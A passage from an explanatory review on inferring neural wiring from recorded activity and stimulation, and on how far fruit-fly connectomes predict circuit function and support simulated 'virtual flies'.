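Hidden neurons can also relay signals. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximate formula for this case in networks of GLM neurons. In this formula, the measured interaction from one neuron to another equals the true interaction plus a correction for each path between them through hidden neurons. The correction for a path is the product of its connection strengths and the gains of the hidden neurons along it, where a neuron's gain is the change in its firing rate per unit of input.

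For example, suppose that neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a strength of 1. It also excites a hidden neuron 3 with a strength of 1, and neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a strength of −2. If neuron 3 has a gain of 0.4 and no effect on itself, the total measured interaction from 1 to 2 is

1 + (−2)(0.4)(1) = 0.2

The synapse thus appears to have a fifth of its true strength. Its apparent time course also changes, because the direct excitation arrives before the relayed inhibition. Neuron 1 therefore appears to excite neuron 2 and then inhibit it, which a single synapse following Dale's law would not do. Brinkman and colleagues found a qualitative match with earlier measurements of this type of circuit.

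In a large network, the size of the distortion depends on how synaptic strength scales with the number of neurons N. Suppose N is 10,000 and typical strengths are 1/√N, or 0.01. A path through one hidden neuron then contributes about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, ignoring gains. With random signs, 10,000 such paths add up to about √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, as much as the direct connection. If strengths were 1/N instead, the same sum would be only about 1 percent of the direct connection. Brinkman and colleagues cite experiments that found the 1/√N scaling, under which hidden neurons can substantially distort the inferred connections when only a small fraction of a circuit is recorded.

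The formula also doesn't account for the false link in the example with Z. No signal travels from A to B there, so the formula gives a correction of zero, but the regression finds a weight of 0.5. The formula misses this because its derivation ignores fluctuations in the hidden neurons' input and assumes that the experimenter can measure the effective interactions without error. Hidden relays and hidden common sources are separate causes of false links, and both are likely to affect a real recording. The modeler also can't work backward from the measured interactions to the hidden circuit, because different hidden circuits can produce nearly the same interactions.

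Hidden neurons are less of a problem if the set of observed neurons changes during the recording. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* describes a simulated network of 50 GLM neurons in which only two were observed at each time step, and the pair changed over time. After 5.5 simulated hours, the inferred weights had a correlation of about 0.84 with the true ones, and only 4 of the 448 nonzero weights had the wrong sign. A microscope that scans across a circuit could collect data in this way. However, the fitted model had the same form as the network that generated the data, and no model has exactly the same form as a real brain.

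### False links with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, asked what happens if an experimenter records every neuron for an unlimited time but the model is slightly wrong. They simulated a ring of neurons in which connection weights depended only on the distance between two neurons, following a Mexican-hat profile with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single number, r, multiplied all the weights. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) explains that a low r gave a network that mostly passed on its input, as in a sensory area, a medium r gave one that amplified it, and a high r gave a memory network that formed its own activity patterns. Changing r did not change the pattern of connections, so the inferred pattern should have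 stayed the same too.

Das and Fiete found that when recurrence was strong, a wide range of inference methods wrongly identified connections between neurons that were highly correlated but unconnected. They traced the errors to a mismatch between the network's true dynamics and the model used for inference, and they consider this mismatch inevitable with real neurons.

A simple calculation shows why strong correlation makes a small mismatch so harmful. Let B copy A exactly, so that the true weight from A is 1, and let a third neuron C have no effect on B. A and C both have variance 1, and the experimenter records both. The only flaw in the model is that it ignores a small measurement error in A, with variance 0.1. With unlimited data, a regression of B on A and C gives these weights:

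| Correlation between A and C | Inferred weight from A (true value 1) | Inferred weight from C (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

When A and C have nearly identical activity, C's clean signal matches A's true activity better than the noisy recording of A does, so the regression wrongly attributes most of A's influence to C. An incorrect nonlinearity or time constant in the model can have a similar effect.

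Recorded brain activity seems to come from the range where this matters. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, a network model needed a recurrence of about 0.82, on a scale where activity becomes unstable at 1, to match the covariances in the data. A version with a recurrence of 0.1 did not match them.

Das and Fiete propose suppressing the network with a simple inhibitory input and recording its activity far from its usual equilibrium. The network's feedback then no longer sustains its usual patterns, so the activity of unconnected neurons is less likely to rise and fall together. With enough of this data, they suggest, simple correlation could estimate the wiring much better than sophisticated algorithms applied to ordinary activity. The experiment is relatively easy because the input doesn't have to target single neurons. So far, the evidence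 comes from simulations.

### Using only the fastest fluctuations

A more recent theory makes use of timing. Synapses and cell membranes smooth out rapid fluctuations, so a signal that passes through two synapses loses more of its high-frequency content than a signal that passes through one. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, showed that in a large network, the correlation between neurons i and j at high frequencies is approximately

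Cᵢⱼ ≈ Vᵢⱼ·Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢᵢ·Vⱼᵢ*

Vᵢⱼ is the effective direct connection from j to i, Vⱼᵢ is the one from i to j, and the star marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time. Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ describe each neuron's own fluctuations. The formula has no terms for other neurons, so the experimenter need not record them, and it holds for many kinds of model neurons. In a simulation of 1,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the team recorded 200 for 5.6 hours and reconstructed connections between them.

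The method still requires the network to be in a stationary, asynchronous state, without large collective patterns. External inputs must also be independent across cells, apart from some correlated sources that the theory can include. Das and Fiete's memory network, with its self-sustained patterns, seems to fall outside these conditions. Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network may meet them under one set of inputs but not another, so an experimenter could choose suitable stretches of a recording. Neuron Z would still produce a false link, because its influence on A and B is as strong at high frequencies as at low ones. And because V is the product of the synapse's strength and the receiving cell's responsiveness, a weak synapse onto a responsive cell can look like a strong synapse onto an unresponsive one.

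### Which synapses must exist?

Another approach is to give up on finding a single answer and describe all the wirings that fit. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, did this for neurons whose steady firing rate is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. In their simplest example, two input neurons drive a neuron with the rate

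y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

When both inputs are 1, y is 1, so w₁ + w₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, which can be read as firing below a baseline, y is 0. This requires only that w₁ − w₂ be zero or negative, because the threshold turns every negative input into an output of 0. Together, these conditions mean that w₂ is at least 0.5, while w₁ can be positive, zero or negative. The synapse from the second neuron must therefore exist and be excitatory, but the data don't determine whether the synapse from the first neuron exists or, if it does, whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. Without the threshold, both weights would have to be exactly 0.5.

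Biswas and Fitzgerald call a synapse "certain" if it has the same sign in every solution. Knowing the biology can make more synapses certain. In the example, if the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²), must be less than 1, w₁ has to be positive too. For a recurrent network, the calculation can be done separately for each neuron, because a neuron's steady response depends only on its own incoming weights. The method therefore works for large networks. An anatomist can check its predictions. But it assumes that the experimenter has recorded every relevant neuron, so Z would undermine it as well.

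### What stimulation adds

Recording alone, however long, cannot distinguish the circuit with hidden Z from the one with a synapse of 0.5, but an experimenter can tell them apart by controlling A. With A held at 2, B's average rises to 1 if the synapse exists and stays at 0 if Z is the common source. A few dozen trials would usually be enough to see the difference.

The experimenter has to compare B with the injected current, not just with A. Suppose the current varies randomly and raises A's variance from 2 to 10. In the circuit with Z, regressing B on A now gives 1/10 = 0.1, which is closer to zero but still wrong. Regressing B on the injected current gives exactly 0, because the current was chosen at random and is independent of Z. In the circuit with a synapse, regressing B on the current gives 0.5.

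If neuron B responds when neuron A is stimulated, A influences B, but the influence may pass through other neurons. To find a synapse, experimenters usually insert an electrode into the receiving cell and look for a current that arrives within a few milliseconds of the stimulation. It is difficult to test enough cells this way.

### Mapping synapses with light

Experimenters can now stimulate chosen neurons by using a hologram to split a laser beam into spots, each covering one light-sensitive cell. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so stimulating cells in groups takes fewer tests than stimulating them one at a time. If exactly one of eight cells connects to the recorded neuron, three tests of four cells each can identify it. The experimenter numbers the cells 0 to 7 in binary, then stimulates all the cells with a 1 in the first position, then those with a 1 in the second, then those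 with a 1 in the third. A response means the connected cell has a 1 in that position, so the three results together give its number. Compressed sensing extends this idea to several connections of unknown strength by looking for a small set of connections that accounts for the summed responses to many overlapping groups.

The calculation is harder because a targeted cell sometimes fails to fire, a spike sometimes fails to release transmitter, and currents also arise without stimulation. Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, built these failures into their model, which estimates the spikes and the synaptic strengths together. They also trained a neural network to separate the current evoked by each stimulus from the tails of earlier ones, so they could stimulate 30 times a second. In slices of mouse cortex, they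 tested about 12,000 targets in groups of ten.

To check the method, they mapped the same cells' connections by stimulating one cell at a time. Precision below is the share of connections found by group stimulation that single-cell stimulation also found, and recall is the share of connections found by single-cell stimulation that group stimulation recovered. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, and PV and SST cells are two types of inhibitory neurons.

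| Connection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PV to pyramidal | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| SST to pyramidal | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Pyramidal to PV | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Pyramidal to pyramidal | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The connections between pyramidal cells, which make up much of the cortex's wiring, were among the harder ones to map. The comparison also can't reveal errors that both kinds of stimulation share. A stronger test was to predict the response to groups that were not used to fit the model. For the PV connections, the predictions explained 71 percent of the variance on average. Group stimulation came close to its final map in less than 0.2 seconds per candidate neuron, while the older method took 1.1 seconds.

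Connections are harder to map in living brains. In *High-throughput in vivo synaptic connectivity mapping of neuronal micro-circuits*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023) stimulated cells one by one in the visual cortex of anesthetized mice and tested up to 100 in about 5 minutes. Conventional methods take several hours, according to *Mapping synapses in real-time* (2026), published by the laboratory's own institute, the Institut de la Vision. Stimulating cells in groups required only a third of the measurements, but it recovered about 60 percent of the connected pairs, and on average just under 40 percent of the links it identified were false positives. Part of the reason is that light spills onto untargeted neurons. Chen and colleagues estimated the chance of activating one at 6.4 percent when they aimed at a single cell and 18.6 percent per spot when they aimed at several. A map with this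 many errors can show how connection rates vary with distance, but it would be a poor basis for an emulation.

### Intervening on hidden variables

When an experimenter can't stimulate individual neurons, it may still be possible to identify the dynamics of a few variables that summarize the whole population. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, introduced a model for this purpose and applied it to mice under light stimulation and to macaques under electrical stimulation. Tolle and colleagues later extended its guarantees from linear to nonlinear dynamics. Their model is

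x(t+1) = m(t)·g(x(t)) + B·u(t) + noise

where x contains the hidden variables, u is the stimulation, and B determines which variables it reaches. The mask m is 0 for a variable under stimulation and 1 otherwise, so stimulation completely cuts a variable off from its past causes. This is called a hard intervention, and it is the equivalent of taking control of A.

Besides requiring that some intervention hit exactly one of every two hidden variables, their proof has three conditions:

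- No two hidden states may give the same noise-free measurement.
- The noise in the dynamics must be Gaussian, and the functions must be smooth.
- Every hidden state must be possible both with and without stimulation.

The pairwise requirement can be met with few interventions, because each variable only needs to be hit by a different combination of them, and k interventions allow 2ᵏ combinations. Ten well-chosen interventions could therefore separate 1,000 variables in principle. Real data require more. In simulations of a system with only two variables, accuracy kept rising as the number of stimulation pulses increased from zero to about 600, and varied amplitudes worked much better than a fixed one.

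The condition on measurements is the hardest to meet. It fails if a neuron's activity is not reflected in the recording at all, so the theorem does not apply when the experimenter has never measured Z. In practice, electrical pulses may also not be hard interventions, although simulations suggest that the method tolerates some deviation.

Tolle and colleagues also tested the model on one epilepsy patient, with 99 recording channels and 50 stimulation sites. At a site left out of the training data, the nonlinear model's predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured responses, compared with 0.37 for a linear model. This is a modest test, because the site was just 3.5 millimeters from one used in training and the theory does not cover new sites. The model summarized the activity of a large part of a human brain with 25 hidden variables. Even if it identified them perfectly, it would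 describe how these variables influence one another, not which neurons connect.

### What limits stimulation at scale

The number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons. If each candidate takes 0.2 seconds to test, as in the slices, testing 1,000 candidates for one receiving cell takes a little over 3 minutes. Repeating this for 1,000 receiving cells takes 56 hours, not counting the time to insert an electrode into each. At the same rate, a million neurons would take about 6,300 years.

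Recording from many receiving cells at once would greatly shorten this, and the Paris laboratory hopes to replace the electrode with fluorescent indicators. But a single synapse typically changes the receiving cell's voltage by only about 1 millivolt, usually far too little to make it fire, so calcium imaging would miss most connections. Sufficiently sensitive voltage indicators could in principle detect them. Stimulating larger groups also helps only up to a point. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, Triplett and colleagues found that groups of 20 worked best, because larger groups make it harder to tell which cells fired. In their experiments, the optics and the time needed to compute the holograms limited most maps to several hundred cells.

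Choosing stimuli carefully can reduce the experimental work. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024) describes an algorithm that picks the next stimulation pattern based on what it would add to the model, and tests the algorithm on data from mouse motor cortex. The method assumes that the population's dynamics follow a small number of shared patterns. With ten shared patterns, a model of 1,000 neurons has roughly 20,000 unknowns instead of a million, but it may not capture individual synapses accurately. *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps* (2026) also treats the choice of the next target as the main design problem, because exhaustive mapping scales poorly.

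For now, causal mapping of a nearly complete nervous system is realistic only in very small animals such as the worm, where experimenters have stimulated neurons one by one and recorded the responses of the others. In mammals, mapping every synapse in a piece of tissue still requires slicing the tissue.

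## Does a complete wiring diagram settle what a circuit does?

Anatomists have mapped the whole central nervous system of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in both sexes, so the fly is the main test of how much a modeler can predict from a complete wiring diagram. So far, models built on fly connectomes have been surprisingly good at predicting which neurons respond to a stimulus. They are worse at predicting anything that depends on timing, unless the modeler also knows the circuit's function or has recorded from some of its neurons.

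### What the map leaves out

Modelers write a connectome as a matrix in which Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. A simulation needs a weight wᵢⱼ, and the usual way to get one is

wᵢⱼ = sⱼ·a·Nᵢⱼ

where sⱼ is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and a is the effect of a single synapse. The connectome gives only Nᵢⱼ directly. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists several other quantities that a simulation needs and the matrix lacks.

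| Property | In the connectome? | What modelers use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Yes | |
| Number of synapses | Yes | |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | Indirectly | A neurotransmitter inferred from images or gene activity |
| Effect of one synapse | No | A fitted or assumed constant |
| Delay | No | An assumed value |
| Threshold and time constant | No | One value for all neurons, or one per cell type |
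| Electrical synapses | Usually not | Most models omit them |

A connectome also omits neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Because it captures the brain at a single moment, it doesn't show how the synapses changed over the animal's life.

Anatomy alone has still led to correct predictions. Kyllmann and Keesey describe an example, the Dm3 neurons in the visual part of the fly's brain. Researchers knew of two subtypes, whose fibers seemed scattered at random. When they sorted the cells by their connections, they found a third subtype and saw that the fibers of each subtype line up with one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They then used these cells' connections with three other cell types to predict a circuit for detecting shapes and edges, and later recordings in living flies confirmed the prediction.

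### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The missing properties can matter a great deal even in a circuit of three cells. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the pyloric circuit of lobsters and crabs, the standard example of degeneracy. A pacemaker group fires a burst of spikes, then a neuron called LP fires, then a group called PY, and the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The chemical synapses are all inhibitory, and LP and PY fire when the inhibition from the pacemaker wears off.

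The model had one neuron for each of the three groups and seven synapses between them. The team chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, with different densities of ion channels. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, and the other three could have any of six. The strengths ranged from zero to a level that practically fixes the receiving cell's voltage. The number of combinations is

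(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated them all. In 4,047,375 networks, or 20 percent, the three neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of these rhythms, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 networks, or 2.2 percent of the total, all 15 features fell within the range recorded in the lobsters.

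These successful networks had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took on every tested strength, including zero. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in the real animal. When the team kept only the networks that matched one medium-speed rhythm to within 10 percent on all 15 features, 633 remained, and most of their synapses still covered the whole range of strengths.

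Prinz and colleagues show five networks with identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. The first produces a rhythm in which the neurons fire in the correct order, and in the second LP and PY fire in reverse order. In the third, PY fires only on every second cycle. In the fourth, the bursts are irregular, and in the fifth, LP fires continuously while the other two neurons are silent. Someone with a perfect map of this circuit, including the strength of every synapse, could not tell which of these patterns it produces.

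A follow-up study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, started from 100 parameter sets with similar output and found that the rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the ion channels. This circuit is therefore most sensitive to properties that electron microscopy does not show. It may be an unusually hard case for connectomics, since several of its cells can generate rhythms on their own. Producing the rhythm is also a lenient test. Prinz and colleagues suggest many of the successful networks might fail if they also had to work under the neuromodulators that a real lobster releases.

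### What a few recordings add

If the wiring is known but the properties of the neurons are not, recordings of activity could supply the missing information. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how many neurons researchers would need to record. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" standing in for the animal and a "student" as the model. The student had the same connections as the teacher but started without the teacher's gains (how strongly each neuron responds to input) and biases (which shift its threshold). They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether the remaining neurons matched too.

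A typical network of this kind follows the equation

τ·dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·φ(gⱼ·xⱼ + bⱼ)

where xᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, τ is the time constant, φ turns voltage into firing rate, and gⱼ and bⱼ are the gain and bias of neuron j. For 1,000 neurons, the student has 2,000 unknown gains and biases. Without the connectome, it would also have a million unknown weights.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome is often not enough to determine a circuit's dynamics. A student network with the teacher network's wiring can learn to perform the same task and still have different dynamics. Recording a small subset of the neurons can remove this ambiguity.

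An example with two groups of neurons, A and B, makes both results plausible. Suppose that each group excites itself and the other with a weight of 1, and that firing rate is simply gain times voltage. Both groups then receive the same input, so after a short time they have the same voltage x, and

τ·dx/dt = −x + (g_A + g_B)·x

The activity dies away with a time constant of τ/(1 − g_A − g_B). If τ is 10 milliseconds, the time constant is 20 milliseconds when the gains add up to 0.5 and 100 milliseconds when they add up to 0.9, so a signal lasts five times longer in the same wiring. An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from the connectome, but can by recording A. The same recording also reveals the voltage of B, because the connectome shows that B receives the same input. It would do the same for a thousand more groups that shared this input. If the activity were a mixture of two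 independent patterns, the experimenter would need two well-chosen recordings.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found more generally that the number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it), not on the size of the network. Two of their teachers used real fly wiring, one from the circuit that controls the larva's muscles and the other from the circuit for the adult's sense of direction. The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance when enough others were recorded, but it failed if it did not have the connectome. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

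In this example, gains of 0.8 and 0.1 produce the same activity as gains of 0.1 and 0.8, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by recording the undisturbed network. But if the experimenter silences B, the time constant falls to 50 milliseconds in one case and 11 in the other. A student model can therefore match the activity of every neuron in the intact circuit and still mispredict the effect of a perturbation.

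The student also had an error-free copy of the teacher's wiring, which no real modeler has. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) examines what happens without one. In the fly's compass circuit, a patch of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns. Earlier work had shown that each of the four existing connectomes of this circuit can be turned into a working compass by rescaling a handful of cell types. However, parameters trained on one connectome did not carry over to another. Refitting about 30 cell-type gains compensated for differences in how the reconstructions had filtered their synapses, but not for differences in synapse detection or between individual flies. A modeler who wants to emulate a particular fly therefore can't simply reuse another fly's parameters.

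### Training a fly's visual system to see motion

Sometimes a modeler knows what a circuit does but has no recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used this kind of knowledge to fill in the missing parameters in a model of the pathways that detect visual motion. Motion detection is a hard test for a connectome because the circuit has to compare the light at one point of the eye with the light at a neighboring point a moment earlier. This requires some signals to arrive later than others, and electron microscopy doesn't show how fast a neuron responds.

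The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The team assumed that all neurons of a type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and that the effect of one synapse depends only on the types of the two cells it connects. They used data on neurotransmitters and receptors to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. This left 734 free parameters, about 600 of them synapse strengths, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

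The team then trained the network on film clips to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in the image. A second network produced the estimate from only the neurons' current activity, so the model of the fly's circuit had to do the comparison over time. The training used no neural recordings. The team trained 50 copies from different starting points, took the ten that performed best, and compared their neurons with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

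Some fly neurons respond to brightening and others to darkening. Researchers had established which change 32 cell types respond to, and the median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, while the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and that the cells that provide their input are not selective for the direction of motion.

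When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the full connectome but set the parameters at random, the model still predicted the preference for light or dark accurately, but it predicted selectivity for direction poorly. In a simple chain of neurons, whether a cell prefers light or dark depends on how many inhibitory synapses lie between it and the eye, which the wiring diagram and the signs of the synapses determine. Selectivity for direction also depends on how quickly the neurons respond, so the model needs training to predict it. Models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed pattern from cell to cell, predicted activity badly even after training.

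This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can reveal what individual neurons do, but several things made the task easier. Decades of research had established that these cells compute motion, which suggested what to train the model to do. Nobody could write down a comparable training task for most of the brain. The visual system also repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times, which is why so few parameters were enough. The 50 copies had different parameter values, so the method predicted activity without identifying the parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues treat this variety as useful, because a prediction shared across the copies deserves more confidence. They also make the testable prediction that a cell type called TmY3 belongs to a second motion pathway, separate from T4 and T5.

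### One constant for the whole brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated a brain of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses without training the model. They modeled each cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and, as Mineault explains, gave every neuron the same threshold, time constant and delay. The effect of one synapse, a in the formula for wᵢⱼ above, was a single number for the entire brain, which the team set by trial and error.

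Shiu and colleagues experimented on this model by activating some neurons and seeing which others fired. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to these tastes and which the fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the brain's feeding region one after another to find those that would make a motor neuron fire, then tested the predictions in living flies with optogenetics. The model also correctly predicted how different tastes interact. Stimulating the antennae's touch sensors in the model activated a small group of neurons known to control grooming.

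One reason such a crude model works may be that these questions concern which neurons become active. If sugar-sensing cells connect to a feeding neuron through many excitatory synapses and only a few steps, the feeding neuron will probably fire for a wide range of thresholds and delays. The random-parameter models of the visual system succeeded at the same kind of question. Mineault adds that wiring differs little from fly to fly and accounts for much of what a fly's neurons do, while learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Success in the fly is therefore weak evidence that the same shortcut would work in a mouse.

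### Does the exact wiring matter?

A model that uses a connectome may work for reasons that have little to do with the connectome. The standard check is to scramble the wiring and run the model again. The fairest way is to swap the targets of two connections at a time, so that A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. Each neuron then keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections (its degree) but has different partners.

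*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) applied this check to the visual model of Lappalainen and colleagues. The networks had to learn the direction of a moving edge, and Dhiman compared their errors after 5 and 10 training steps. A positive number in the table means the real wiring did better.

| Starting parameters | Scrambled network | Extra error after 5 steps | Extra error after 10 steps |
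|---|---|---|---|
| Already trained on the real wiring | Fully random | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Random | Fully random | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Random | Same degrees | 0.0003 | −0.002 |

The real wiring had a large advantage in the top row because the scrambled network had inherited parameters tuned to a different circuit. When both networks started from scratch, the advantage disappeared. The real wiring also seemed to need less neural activity than a fully random network, but this difference disappeared when the scrambled network had the same degrees as the real one.

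Dhiman's result is a good warning about careless comparisons, but it is weak evidence about whether the connectome matters for what the neurons do. The networks were trained for only ten steps, and their errors were all around 0.5. If the software averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as is common, a network that always output zero would have an error of exactly 0.5. In that case, none of the networks had learned anything yet. The scrambling was also mild, because 250,000 swaps can change at most a third of the connections. Most importantly, Dhiman measured how fast the networks learned, whereas Lappalainen and colleagues had compared the activity of single neurons with recordings and found that the detailed wiring made a clear difference.

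Other work suggests that the importance of the exact wiring depends on which property of the circuit is being studied. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the overall response of a simulated larval brain depends on how many connections each neuron has and how strong they are, while the exact wiring determines where particular inputs go and how activity is organized in the mushroom body, a center for learning. Scrambling the wiring while keeping those two properties fixed might therefore leave the brain about as active as before but send signals from the taste of sugar to the wrong muscles.

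Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, studied a simulated circuit for walking that other researchers had pared down to 148 neurons. All but three are inputs and motor neurons, which the search was not allowed to remove. The team drew new values for the unknown parameters 32 times, and the circuit kept its rhythm every time. Removing any one of the other three neurons destroyed the rhythm. However, the test included only parameter values for which the full network produced the rhythm, so it does not show that wiring alone determines function. When the team accepted a somewhat less accurate rhythm, other circuits of about the same size also passed, so the list of essential neurons depends on how strict the test is.

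Mahdavi and colleagues also compared real wiring with scrambled wiring in a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of the spinal cord. They tested whether removing two neurons together does more damage than expected from removing each alone, which would indicate that the neurons work together. In 60 pairs, the real wiring showed no more of this extra damage than the scrambled wiring. However, the simulation treated every synapse as excitatory, so it left out much of what makes a circuit specific.

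### Recovering the parameters from activity

Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in a fly and also mapped the wiring of the same animal. In *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld asked what one could learn from such data. In place of a real fly, they used a trained copy of the visual model, cut down to 13,741 neurons and 434,122 connections, and simulated its response to videos.

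They then fitted a graph neural network, which passes messages along the connections of a given graph. It received the videos, the voltage of every neuron and a binary map of which neurons connect, without synapse counts or signs. It learned a weight for each connection and, for each neuron, two numbers that describe what kind of cell it is. It also learned two general rules, one for how a neuron's voltage becomes a message and one for how a neuron changes its voltage in response to messages. The network was trained to predict how each voltage would change next.

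With strong noise in the simulated neurons, the fitted weights explained 99 percent of the variance in the true weights, the fitted time constants 100 percent, and the fitted resting voltages 98 percent. The two descriptive numbers sorted the neurons into their cell types with 91 percent accuracy, although the network had never been given the types. The network still worked when four out of every five connections in the map were false, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing half the connections. A model that had only learned to reproduce the activity would probably have failed that last test, since the black-box models of the simulated zebrafish made accurate predictions without capturing its mechanism.

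Noise helps for the same reason it can distinguish the chain from the fork. When one neuron fluctuates on its own, the recording shows which others follow. Without noise, the activity of neurons that respond to the same part of the video rises and falls together, so many combinations of weights fit the recording equally well.

This method would be much harder to apply to a real fly. The fitted model had nearly the same form as the simulation and was trained directly on every neuron's voltage, while calcium imaging gives a slow and indirect signal. Allier and colleagues also used an AI agent, Claude Code, to search for values of about 20 training settings that recovered the true parameters accurately and consistently. A real brain's true parameters are unknown, so researchers would have to choose the settings on simulated data and hope that they also suit the animal, or judge them by how well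 the model predicts responses to new perturbations.

### Virtual flies

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced it as a "real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain what the figure measures. Two days later, the company published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not repeat the figure.

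The brain is the model of Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, an existing physics simulation with 87 joints. They run in a loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Food activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates the response over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed, and others trigger grooming. A motor neuron triggers feeding.
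4. Separate controllers turn these commands into movements of the joints, and the new position of the body determines the next sensory input.

The controllers in step 4 had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon Systems compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let a driver control the car without knowing what happens in the engine. In the same way, the brain model determines when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but the controllers coordinate its six legs, so little of the behavior comes from the connectome. The team used only a few of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The virtual fly also has a version of the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

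The remaining result is that the taste of sugar activates feeding neurons and dust activates grooming neurons, which Shiu and colleagues had already shown without a body. Eon Systems itself says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behavior. The simulated fly also would not meet Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for an emulation, which require a model to represent the diversity of cell types, because its neurons all have the same properties.

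Many hobby projects appeared in September 2026, after the research institute Janelia released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Gizmodo (2026) reported on one developer who was training a simulated fly brain to play the video game *Doom*. Frames of the game stimulated sensory neurons, the program translated neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player triggered two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. In another project, the simulated brain played *Super Mario 64*, and Mario jumped about and repeatedly ran into walls.

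Mineault examined the projects with available code and found that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The developer of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it had overlearned a single song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome or trained the connectome's own weights. In both cases, the training can account for nearly all of the behavior. A trained readout can produce complicated behavior from almost any network whose activity is varied enough, including a random one.

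Mineault is more hopeful about the new connectome. It includes the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that move the legs and wings, so a future model could replace Eon's trained controllers with the fly's own wiring. Getting this to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem. Anyone who attempts it could also scramble the connectome while keeping every neuron's degree, tune everything else the same way, and see whether the simulated fly still finds its food. Eon's account does not report this simple test.

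## Why has the worm, with about 300 neurons, not been emulated?

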